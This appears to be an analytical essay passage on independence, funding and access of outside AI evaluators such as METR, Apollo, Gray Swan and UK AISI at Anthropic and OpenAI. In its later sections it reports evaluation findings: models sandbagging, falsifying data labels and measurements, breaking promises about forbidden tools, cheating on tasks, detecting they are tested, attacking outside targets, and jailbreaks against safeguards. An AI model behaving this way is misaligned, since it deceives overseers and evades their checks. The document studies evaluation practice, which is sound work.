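*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in the standard. The standard's checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

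Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, published on November 5, 2026. One of the evaluators had been talking to Anthropic about a job, yet METR's checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. That answer was correct, and Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the talks, so readers could find out about them. But a rule covering job offers would have made METR consider whether that person should work on the assessment at all.

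Another gap is that the requirement on control covers only the developer whose model the evaluator is testing, not that developer's rivals. OpenAI could therefore control a firm that evaluates Anthropic's models without breaking the requirement, though the firm would have to disclose any equity stake OpenAI held. American heart specialists follow a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

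Bak-Coleman also imagines a brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and founds an evaluator that their father's charity pays for. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity. He worries that if he writes a harsh report, he will lose the offer and won't be invited back, so he writes a favorable one. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal the problem.

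AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts would still cover the brother, but he would have to recognize his own conflict and admit it. Specific questions leave less room for self-deception. Adding questions about the past four years, pending job offers and close relatives would add very little work for evaluators.

### The evaluators' open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum took a firmer line in an open letter on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that frontier developers should not own or govern the organizations they embed, and that those organizations "should not have other significant commercial business with them" or accept any payment or reward that depends on their findings. More than 100 people signed the letter at first, and the number later passed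 200.

The letter therefore rules out some ties that AEF-1 would only require an evaluator to disclose. It doesn't rule out ordinary fees, so Apollo could charge for its time and still qualify. The letter also asks for funding arrangements that give evaluators confidence they will stay funded after unflattering conclusions, and for as much access as the developer's highly privileged employees have.

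The rule's reach depends on the word "significant", which the letter doesn't define. Gray Swan sells attack tools and filters to several frontier developers, and Irregular helps train some of their models. Either would probably have to give up that work to embed staff at the same companies. The rule is sensible, since the other sales could easily be worth more than the evaluation, but it would exclude some of the people who know most about attacking AI systems.

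Many of the signatories also stand to benefit from the rule, including the heads or staff of Transluce, FAR.AI, SecureBio and METR, which would face less competition if consulting firms and software sellers couldn't qualify. But they all signed in a personal capacity, and the chief executive of the venture-backed Vals AI and several academics with no evaluation business signed too.

### Assurance levels

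An evaluator with no financial tie to a developer may still have to rely on its claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* addresses this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organization. At AAL-4, they could "rule out the possibility of materially significant deception by the auditee".

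Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent it runs internally. An auditor with little access might read a description of the monitoring and try it on one model. With more access, the auditor could compare the company's records with its computing use and interview the engineers. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to show that nobody had altered the records or kept a group of agents out of them.

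The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for all frontier developers. It suggests AAL-2, which gives auditors more access to private information and relies less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

Legal form and funding don't determine the level of assurance an auditor can reach. A donor-funded evaluator that sees only the company's summaries can offer less assurance than a paid firm with access to the original records. But the paid firm may have more reason to soften its findings, so readers need to know both what an auditor could see and who funded it.

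*Frontier AI Auditing* treats independence as a separate requirement. It says auditors should be "free from commercial or political influence", choose their own measures instead of checking the company's preferred ones, and work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. It also calls for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

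### METR and Faculty at Anthropic

The outside evaluators embedded at Anthropic have very different financial ties to it. METR's six embedded researchers have nearly the same access as employees, and METR charges nothing but accepts free tokens. Anthropic pays Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business venture with Anthropic.

AEF-1 would probably let Faculty evaluate Anthropic if Faculty disclosed these ties. Under the open letter, the answer depends on whether the venture is "significant". Accenture's total revenue is the wrong measure of this, because the partners who run the venture would care about its own results and might complain if a report from another part of the company put customers off. Revenue of $50 million from the venture would be less than 0.1% of Accenture's yearly total of around $70 billion, but far more than Faculty could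 expect to earn from an evaluation.

Using Faculty still has some advantages. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, and a large consulting group can supply staff quickly. Accenture would also survive losing Anthropic as a client, whereas a small evaluator might not. If Accenture kept the venture's managers away from Faculty's findings and published the size of both contracts, readers could at least judge the conflict.

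METR has fewer financial ties, but Anthropic still chose it, including for the November 5 assessment. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic invited METR to study about 11 weeks of internal data and interview staff while it was preparing to go public. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase came from AI itself.

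This finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for slower progress. But prospective shareholders might have liked it, so it is only modest evidence that METR would publish something Anthropic strongly disliked. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" and that many of those conclusions matched his own. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot and had made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement.

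### OpenAI's agreements of November 16

Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI in September. The four agreements OpenAI signed in November were much narrower. The company linked them to a different promise, the voluntary White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo, a public benefit corporation, will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests don't draw out such behavior, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. Apollo can also suggest employees for the list of those it may talk to.

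METR, a nonprofit, has more freedom within a similar boundary. OpenAI limited the first assessment to its largest reinforcement learning run. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and decides how to search for misbehavior. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment covered less. METR had also asked to study internal incidents. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depended on the two agreeing on its scope.

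Transluce, also a nonprofit, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. The two plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how test results affect release decisions. The later work could be the most revealing, since a good test has little value if managers ignore the result.

Goodfire, a venture-backed company, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish some findings. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. It fits what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, in which outsiders add expertise to the developer's team. The work may do more to make models safer than a critical report would, but "independent assessment" does not describe it well.

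Goodfire also has ties to both OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, which invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire isn't desperate to please OpenAI. But the offer also shows Goodfire's investors how much OpenAI's goodwill could be worth, and the two companies could resume talks.

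It is less clear who pays for the work. METR takes no compensation. Apollo generally asks for market rates, and OpenAI has said it offers payment to all its outside assessors, so OpenAI probably pays Apollo. Transluce is funded mainly by grants and donations, but OpenAI may still cover some of its costs. Publishing the fee for each agreement, or stating that there is none, would remove the guesswork without revealing anything about a model.

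Critics have focused more on access than on money. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that he had watched outside assessors negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

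OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is a fair point about a first attempt, and no law required the company to let anyone in. Some limits also make sense, since a Slack search could expose customers' data and employees' private complaints.

The division of the work is a more serious weakness. Each assessor has its own subject, and Mowshowitz notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Four careful reports could all be reassuring even if OpenAI had broken one of those commitments. Only OpenAI, which approved all four scopes, could have seen the gap beforehand. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed outside assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

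### Zico Kolter at OpenAI and Gray Swan

Zico Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, which tests OpenAI's models, and sits on OpenAI's board. In 2024 he became chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's release until OpenAI deals with a safety concern. Such a committee gets some of its evidence from outside testers, so Kolter could judge a model based on his own company's work.

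The conflict could affect OpenAI's choice of supplier, because staff know that a director has an interest in one of the candidates. If a rival firm criticized a safeguard that Gray Swan had tested, Kolter would have a personal reason to doubt the rival. Gray Swan, which Kolter co-founded, also holds some secrets of OpenAI's competitors because it handles unreleased models from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both companies still use Gray Swan, which suggests that they consider its precautions adequate.

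AEF-1 deals poorly with Kolter being a director of both OpenAI and Gray Swan. Sharing a director doesn't by itself give OpenAI control of Gray Swan. If Kolter takes no part in testing OpenAI's models, Gray Swan can truthfully report that nobody working on the evaluation also works for the developer. Only the general duty to disclose potential conflicts clearly applies.

Boards commonly handle such conflicts through disclosure and recusal, where the director leaves the discussion and doesn't vote. OpenAI and Gray Swan do not appear to have published terms for Kolter's disclosure or recusal. At a minimum, he would need to stay out of OpenAI's decisions to hire or pay Gray Swan, and out of Gray Swan's work on OpenAI and its competitors. System cards that cite Gray Swan could mention his role in a sentence.

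Recusal would be harder when the committee considers a new model. If Gray Swan's results are important evidence, Kolter might have to miss the discussion where the committee most needs him, since few people know as much about how safeguards fail. OpenAI could instead have another tester repeat Gray Swan's most important attacks before the committee meets. This would cost a little more but would let him contribute without relying solely on his own firm's results.

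### How the evaluators compare

The developer selected the evaluator in every case in the table.

| Evaluator and developer | Form | Does the developer pay? | Scope | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nonprofit | No fee, free tokens | Access close to employees' | An evaluator discussed a job there during the November assessment |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Part of Accenture | Yes | Not clear | Accenture shares a venture with Anthropic |
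| METR at OpenAI | Nonprofit | No fee | One training run; METR sets priorities within it | Some staff used to work at OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Nonprofit | Not clear | OpenAI's post-training tests, for six weeks | A co-author of an earlier report on GPT-4o had consulted for OpenAI |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | Probably | Agreed claims, models and periods | Cites its laboratory work when selling its software |
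| Goodfire at OpenAI | Investor-backed company | Not clear | Mainly helps OpenAI's researchers | Anthropic invested; OpenAI reportedly wanted to buy it |
| Gray Swan, testing OpenAI's models | Investor-backed company | Yes, as a customer | Attack testing | Co-founder sits on OpenAI's board |

The nonprofits are the most independent of developers in payment and other business, but a for-profit evaluator can have the stricter rule on personal interests. Apollo's published norms keep anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. METR promises to disclose conflicts it can't remove, and one of its evaluators worked on the Anthropic assessment while discussing a job at the company. Apollo might not count job talks as a financial interest, and outsiders can't easily check how it applies its norms. A charity or a venture-backed company could adopt Apollo's rule at any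 time.

The scope of an evaluator's access doesn't depend on its legal form either. METR has broad access at Anthropic but narrow access at OpenAI, though its charitable status and donors are the same.

The nonprofits are also less separate than their number suggests. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces shared funders, board members and former laboratory staff among the Forum's twelve member organizations. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former executive of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Overlap is hard to avoid in a field with so few experienced people, and it doesn't prove that anyone softened a finding. But if METR and Transluce hired from the same circle and overlooked the same risk, using both would help a developer less than it seemed to.

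### Cutting the link between payer and tester

"To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC (2026), in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One simple remedy would be for the developer to pay for several years of work up front, with no right to a refund. If it paid $9 million for three years, an evaluator that published a damaging report in the first year would still have $6 million for the other two. The evaluator would worry about renewal only near the end of the contract, but the developer would still choose whom to hire.

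Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would gather the founding members and provide the first money. The plan argues that philanthropy has helped fill the funding gap but is too unpredictable and small to support enough evaluators. Unlike the Forum's existing AI Safety Fund, which makes research grants, this fund would pay for assessments.

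Suppose five developers each need four embedded teams of six people, and each person costs $500,000 a year including overheads. At $3 million each, the 20 teams would cost $60 million a year, or $12 million per developer. A developer that disliked a report couldn't cut that evaluator's pay, because the money would already be in a shared fund.

The main objection to pooled funding, which also applies to the AI Safety Fund, is that developers could act together against an evaluator whose findings embarrassed them all. An evaluator that offends one paying client today can look for work with another, but if all its income came from a fund run by the developers' own industry body, a single unfavorable funding decision could close it.

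Supporters can answer that contributors don't have to govern the fund. Developers could commit their contributions several years ahead, and a board with a majority of outsiders could choose the evaluators and set the scope of their work. Donors and governments could add money, so that no group provided most of it. These safeguards would work only if they were in place before the first payment, because developers would have little reason to give up control later. By the same reasoning, the Frontier Model Forum could reasonably collect the money but would be a poor choice to decide how to spend it.

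A voluntary fund is also weak because any member can leave. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act solved this problem for the board that oversees American auditors by requiring listed companies to pay it a fee. A similar levy on frontier developers would need a law, and the Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments.

An experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, suggests that this kind of reform can work. Factories there had to commission audits, and used to choose and pay their own auditors. For two years, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors rechecked a sample of the readings. Auditors under the old system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Those under the new system reported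 far more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

The experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so it doesn't show that a common fund would have worked by itself. The random assignment may have mattered as much. The factories also had a legal duty to admit an auditor, while a frontier developer in the United States could pay its $12 million and still refuse the team that the fund sent. A pooled fund for AI would need its members to promise access to whichever qualified evaluator it chose. Developers would probably accept that more readily if the evaluators had passed a common test of competence and security. The European AI Office has begun to consider what such a test should include, in its workshop report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

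## Whether organizational form decides what gets tested

Investor-backed firms mostly test for hacking and misuse, and donors pay for much of the work on loss of control. That pattern could arise even if money and legal form didn't influence anyone's choices. The stronger, causal claim is that the same people, with the same access to the same models, would test for different risks if they changed their legal form or source of money.

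An ideal experiment would start with two identical teams of twelve that study scheming and have the same agreement to test a developer's models. One would receive $10 million from a foundation, and the other would sell $10 million of shares to a venture fund. If five years later the first team still studied scheming and the second had switched to selling jailbreak tests, the difference would be due to form and funding. Comparing METR with Irregular is a poor substitute, because their founders, skills and access differ too.

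Legal form and funding are separate in principle, but they usually change together, because a charity's team has to set up a company before it can take venture money.

### Outside testers in two system cards

System cards are one way to count who tests what. The table counts the assessments by named outside organizations that have their own section in the main text of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) or *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026). In the table, loss of control includes sabotage, deception, AI self-improvement (whether a model could take over AI research) and monitorability (how easily overseers can detect misbehavior from a model's reasoning and actions).

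| Outside tester | Form | Hacking or biology ability | Safeguards and resistance to attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| METR | Nonprofit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Irregular | Investor-backed company | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gray Swan | Investor-backed company | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | 1 | 1 | 4 |
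| Total | | 5 | 3 | 7 |

None of these 15 accounts mentions payment, so the cards can't show whether paid testers cover different risks from unpaid ones.

Irregular and Gray Swan did no loss-of-control work, as the usual argument predicts. The nonprofits fit the argument less well, since three of their four assessments concerned biology. Whether companies or nonprofits devoted a larger share of their assessments to loss of control depends on how Apollo is classified. If it counts as a company, loss of control made up two of the companies' five assessments and one of the nonprofits' four. If it counts as the nonprofit project it was until January, the figures are none of three and three of six.

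Even the version that favors the argument could easily be a coincidence. Random assignment of the nine non-government assessments would give Irregular and Gray Swan no loss-of-control work about 24% of the time. The assessments also aren't independent, because Irregular did the same kind of work for both cards.

Four private red-teaming organizations also attacked each model's safeguards, but OpenAI did not name them. If all four were investor-backed companies, the companies' column would gain eight assessments, all about misuse, and the evidence for the usual pattern could be much stronger than the table suggests. However, the four could include nonprofits.

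The table also leaves out organizations that only supplied material for OpenAI's own tests. Dyno Therapeutics developed a test of whether a model can predict which modified virus shells will package properly. Velocity Bio, which runs laboratory assays for drug discovery, provided unpublished measurements of 411 mutations in a human protein. A nonprofit did every outside biology assessment in the two cards, but ordinary companies helped OpenAI build its own biology tests. These companies apparently had the data or expertise from their normal business, so their help did not depend on investors caring about biological weapons.

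OpenAI published both cards, only eight weeks apart, and Anthropic or Google might choose other testers. OpenAI also decided whom to invite, so the cards don't show evaluators who offered a test but didn't get access, or risks that nobody offered to examine. The count also gives a three-day assessment the same weight as several weeks of work.

Readers can't always compare results between cards. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in the July card and 34 of 226 in the September card. Irregular may have improved its methods or changed the set of tasks, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in its summary. Results also changed on SecureBio's test of whether agents can reproduce published biological AI models. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals reached 85% of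 the published performance in July, while the comparison figure in September was 69% across six tasks.

Other developers' reports have had gaps too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared several with STREAM, a list of details that readers need to judge a biology or chemistry test. OpenAI's report on o3 met, at least partly, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented test in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19, and the best-documented in the Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. Those reports are more than a year old, and reporting may have improved. Still, system cards would be far better evidence on this question if they also gave, for each outside assessment, how many days the tester had, what the developer paid, and who proposed the topic.

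### Founders, skills and access

The main rival explanation is that founders choose an organizational form to suit work they already want to do, as the founders of Irregular and METR seem to have done. If this explains everything, Irregular would still test models for hacking ability if it became a grant-funded charity.

Organizational form could still shape the field as a whole. If venture money is easier to raise than grants, more of the founders who want to work on security will get started, even if investors don't change anyone's mind. A foundation that wanted more loss-of-control testing would then do better to fund people who already care about it than to persuade security firms to become charities. Founders also don't always choose their organization's form freely. A startup program's rules helped push Luthien into becoming a company.

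In the table, an organization's expertise predicts what it tested better than its legal form does. SecureBio tested biology for both cards, Irregular tested hacking, and Apollo tested deception. A reader could have guessed what SecureBio and Apollo tested from their staff's backgrounds, but probably not from knowing only that SecureBio was a nonprofit and Apollo a company.

But past funding may have produced present skill. Irregular runs FrontierCyber on real devices, and in July a shortage of them slightly reduced the number of challenges it could run. An evaluator that has spent years and millions of dollars on such equipment will naturally keep testing for hacking. To separate skill from funding, we can look at what people could do before they were funded. Irregular's founders, who came from military intelligence, and Gray Swan's, who came from university research, had their skills before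 the funding.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the exception to this specialization. It did six of the 15 assessments, covering hacking, safeguards, sabotage and monitorability. Public money lets it hire different kinds of specialist without finding customers for each one's work. Its range is some evidence that funding affects how many topics an organization can cover, but this is only one institute, and it has unusually good relations with developers.

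Access explains some changes that neither form nor skill can. METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for AI self-improvement, but the main text of Astra's card has no METR section. It reports only OpenAI's own five tests of self-improvement, from which OpenAI concluded that Astra fell below its threshold for High capability. METR was a charity with the same kind of donors in both months. It may have been too busy investigating the Hugging Face attack, or METR and OpenAI may not have agreed on terms.

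UK AISI's work on safeguards changed in a similar way. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours, and expected further attacks to find more. The outside safeguard tests in Astra's card come instead from SecureBio, which sent harmful and harmless biology requests, and from the four unnamed organizations, which found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The improvement may well be real, since OpenAI had trained Astra to resist such attacks and the model did better than its predecessor in OpenAI's internal tests. But the card reports no new attempt by UK AISI to break the safeguards.

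Similarly, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly run tests to verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI relied on its own external red-teaming campaigns, which it said had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks.

This is a problem for the causal claim, which holds access constant. If developers give better access to firms they hire than to outsiders they don't control, legal form and funding could affect testing through access, and holding access constant would hide that effect. The GPT-5.5 case is weak evidence for this. But METR, which refuses fees, has the broadest access of any evaluator at Anthropic, so developers don't seem to follow a consistent rule.

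### Apollo and METR in the same year

Apollo Research comes closest to the imagined experiment. Its work on OpenAI's models looks much the same before and after it became a company in January 2026. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, from its time as a nonprofit project, reported that GPT-5 sometimes submitted falsified measurements to auditors and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. The model also sandbagged, deliberately doing badly on a test to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal.

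As a company, Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, then ran similar tests on Astra. In one simulated research task on AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes repeated the false claims when a human asked about them. Investors did not stop Apollo from looking for this behavior or finding it.

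Its wider agenda did change, toward research on future models and software for businesses. This alone doesn't show the influence of investors, because METR also changed its work, though it stayed a charity and refused developers' money throughout.

In 2025 METR assessed whether GPT-5 posed any of three threats, including making AI researchers more than ten times faster. In early 2026 it assessed how four companies used and monitored AI agents internally.

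| | Apollo Research | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Form in 2025 | Nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor | Charity |
| Form in 2026 | Public benefit corporation with investors | Charity |
| Work in 2025 | Tests of models for deception and sandbagging | Tests of models for dangerous autonomy |
| New in 2026 | Research on future models, staff embedded at OpenAI, attacks on monitoring systems, monitoring software for businesses | Company-wide risk assessments, staff embedded at Anthropic, attacks on monitoring systems |

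Both organizations shifted from testing finished models to studying what happens inside developers. Only one of them changed its organizational form, so the shift probably has another cause. The most likely cause is that the old tests stopped working well.

METR's standard measure, the time horizon, estimates the length of software task a model can complete on its own. When METR ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to cheat unusually often. The score depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts, and METR did not consider it a robust measurement. OpenAI also gave METR updated answers to the questionnaire from the *Frontier Risk Report* and reports of internal incidents. METR (2026) judged from this evidence that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

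Apollo had a related problem with Astra. In 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest, the model's reasoning included statements that it was being tested. Results like these would give either a charity or a company good reason to look for better evidence.

The comparison leaves Apollo's software as the change that organizational form most likely caused, if it caused any, because METR sells nothing to businesses. Even that may overstate the effect of form, since Apollo became a company partly to build the software. Form probably affected the scale of the software more than whether Apollo wanted to build it.

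This comparison covers two organizations over less than a year. Apollo had long discussed becoming a company, so its work in 2025 may already have reflected the plan. METR's circumstances also changed, since its fundraising in 2026 let it afford larger projects. A longer record could still show Apollo's evaluation work shrinking as its software business grows.

### Goodfire and SecureBio

Goodfire has investors, yet its agreement with OpenAI concerns training, where many loss-of-control problems begin. This suggests that venture money doesn't push firms only toward misuse testing. Goodfire has the right skill for the job, and OpenAI can immediately use help finding out why a training run has gone wrong.

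Because the work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, the case suggests that a company can work on loss of control as long as the work is a service the developer wants. Organizational form may affect whether an evaluator acts as a supplier or a judge more than it affects which danger the evaluator studies. But this is a tendency at most, since Apollo, also a company with investors, has agreed to act as a judge.

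Although SecureBio is a charity, it concentrates on misuse, and its work includes narrow reviews for Anthropic. Biological weapons are a misuse risk, but no business customer would buy tests for that risk, so donors fund most of the work.

The split between misuse and loss of control therefore only roughly matches the one between companies and nonprofits. Demand for the tests from ordinary businesses explains the cases better, since it gives Gray Swan, Irregular and Apollo's monitoring software a market that SecureBio lacks.

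### Effects on topics

Organizational form seems to have little effect on which danger a developer asks a particular outside evaluator to test for. OpenAI evidently wants a specialist for each subject, and it would probably still ask Irregular to test for hacking if Irregular became a nonprofit. System cards are therefore a poor place to look for investors' influence, since they mostly show what the developer wanted tested.

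Organizational form is more likely to affect what gets tested when no developer has requested the work. METR chose to measure whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers, while Gray Swan built a filter for businesses. The source of money plausibly matters a good deal for such work, because someone has to pay the staff. The evidence is mostly that each organization's projects suit its funders, which could also happen if founders chose funders to suit the work they already wanted to do.

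### Effects on depth

Venture money can pay for deep testing in some subjects. Irregular ran 226 FrontierCyber challenges on Astra, which solved 86 of them and found previously unknown flaws affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let users read and change any data in a widely used cloud database without logging in. Testing on this scale needs equipment and engineers, which investors are willing to fund. METR could now afford similar testing.

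Money helps less when time is short. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and for two of them it had high-speed access to a version with visible reasoning. It still completed the 10,000 runs of the data-labeling task and 20,000 control runs, in which the instructions explained the harm that false labels would do. Astra falsified labels in 17 of the 10,000 task runs and in none of the control runs. The 95% range for the true rate in that task is about 0.1% to 0.3%.

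But the precision applies only to that simulated task, and the model often suspected it was being tested. OpenAI reports that Apollo does not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given these suspicions and the short testing period. Another 100,000 runs would have narrowed the range, but to resolve this doubt Apollo would have needed time to design more convincing situations.

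UK AISI also ran short of time on Astra and could not finish testing whether the model can evade monitoring while it works as an agent. SecureBio's testing period was also shorter than planned. A company, a government institute and a charity all did less testing than they wanted on the same model, so OpenAI's release schedule probably limited the depth of testing more than anything about the testers did. Organizational form could matter more in quieter periods, when only evaluators with financial reserves can develop new tests between contracts.

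### Effects on what the public learns

Companies and nonprofits both publish their own accounts of their tests. Irregular published its results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and METR wrote its own post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR published the post under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR had accepted the same condition for its GPT-5 report in 2025.

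A month before the GPT-5.6 post, METR published the *Frontier Risk Report*, which also covered OpenAI and which no company could block. METR's legal form and fee policy were the same both times, and OpenAI was a party to both arrangements, so the terms evidently depended on what the two sides negotiated for each project. METR disclosed the approval requirement, which an evaluator of any organizational form can do if its contract allows it.

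OpenAI also published unwelcome findings from several kinds of tester. In simulated hacking exercises, UK AISI saw Astra attack outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. The GPT-5.6 card also includes METR's complaint about cheating, followed by OpenAI's suggestion that the behavior may reflect better instruction-following and training for persistence. Readers can't tell what OpenAI left out, but it did not publish only good news from the testers that sell it services.

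The clearest difference is between named and unnamed testers. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI and the four private organizations all attacked the safeguards, and all of them could see the monitoring model's reasoning and which messages the filters flagged. OpenAI reports that UK AISI broke the cyber safeguards in every round and expected similar attacks to succeed again. It reports that the private organizations' work lasted more than a month and that OpenAI had dealt with all the findings before launch. The card doesn't give the number or severity of the jailbreaks they found.

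Anonymous testing may make models safer faster than a public report would. The organizations' legal forms are unknown, so the comparison can't prove that companies publish less. But a firm that depends on repeat contracts for jailbreak testing can leave its results with the client, while a nonprofit has to show its donors what their money achieved. Of the three possible effects of form, less publication by companies seems the most plausible as a general tendency, but the cards omit the names and payments needed to test it.
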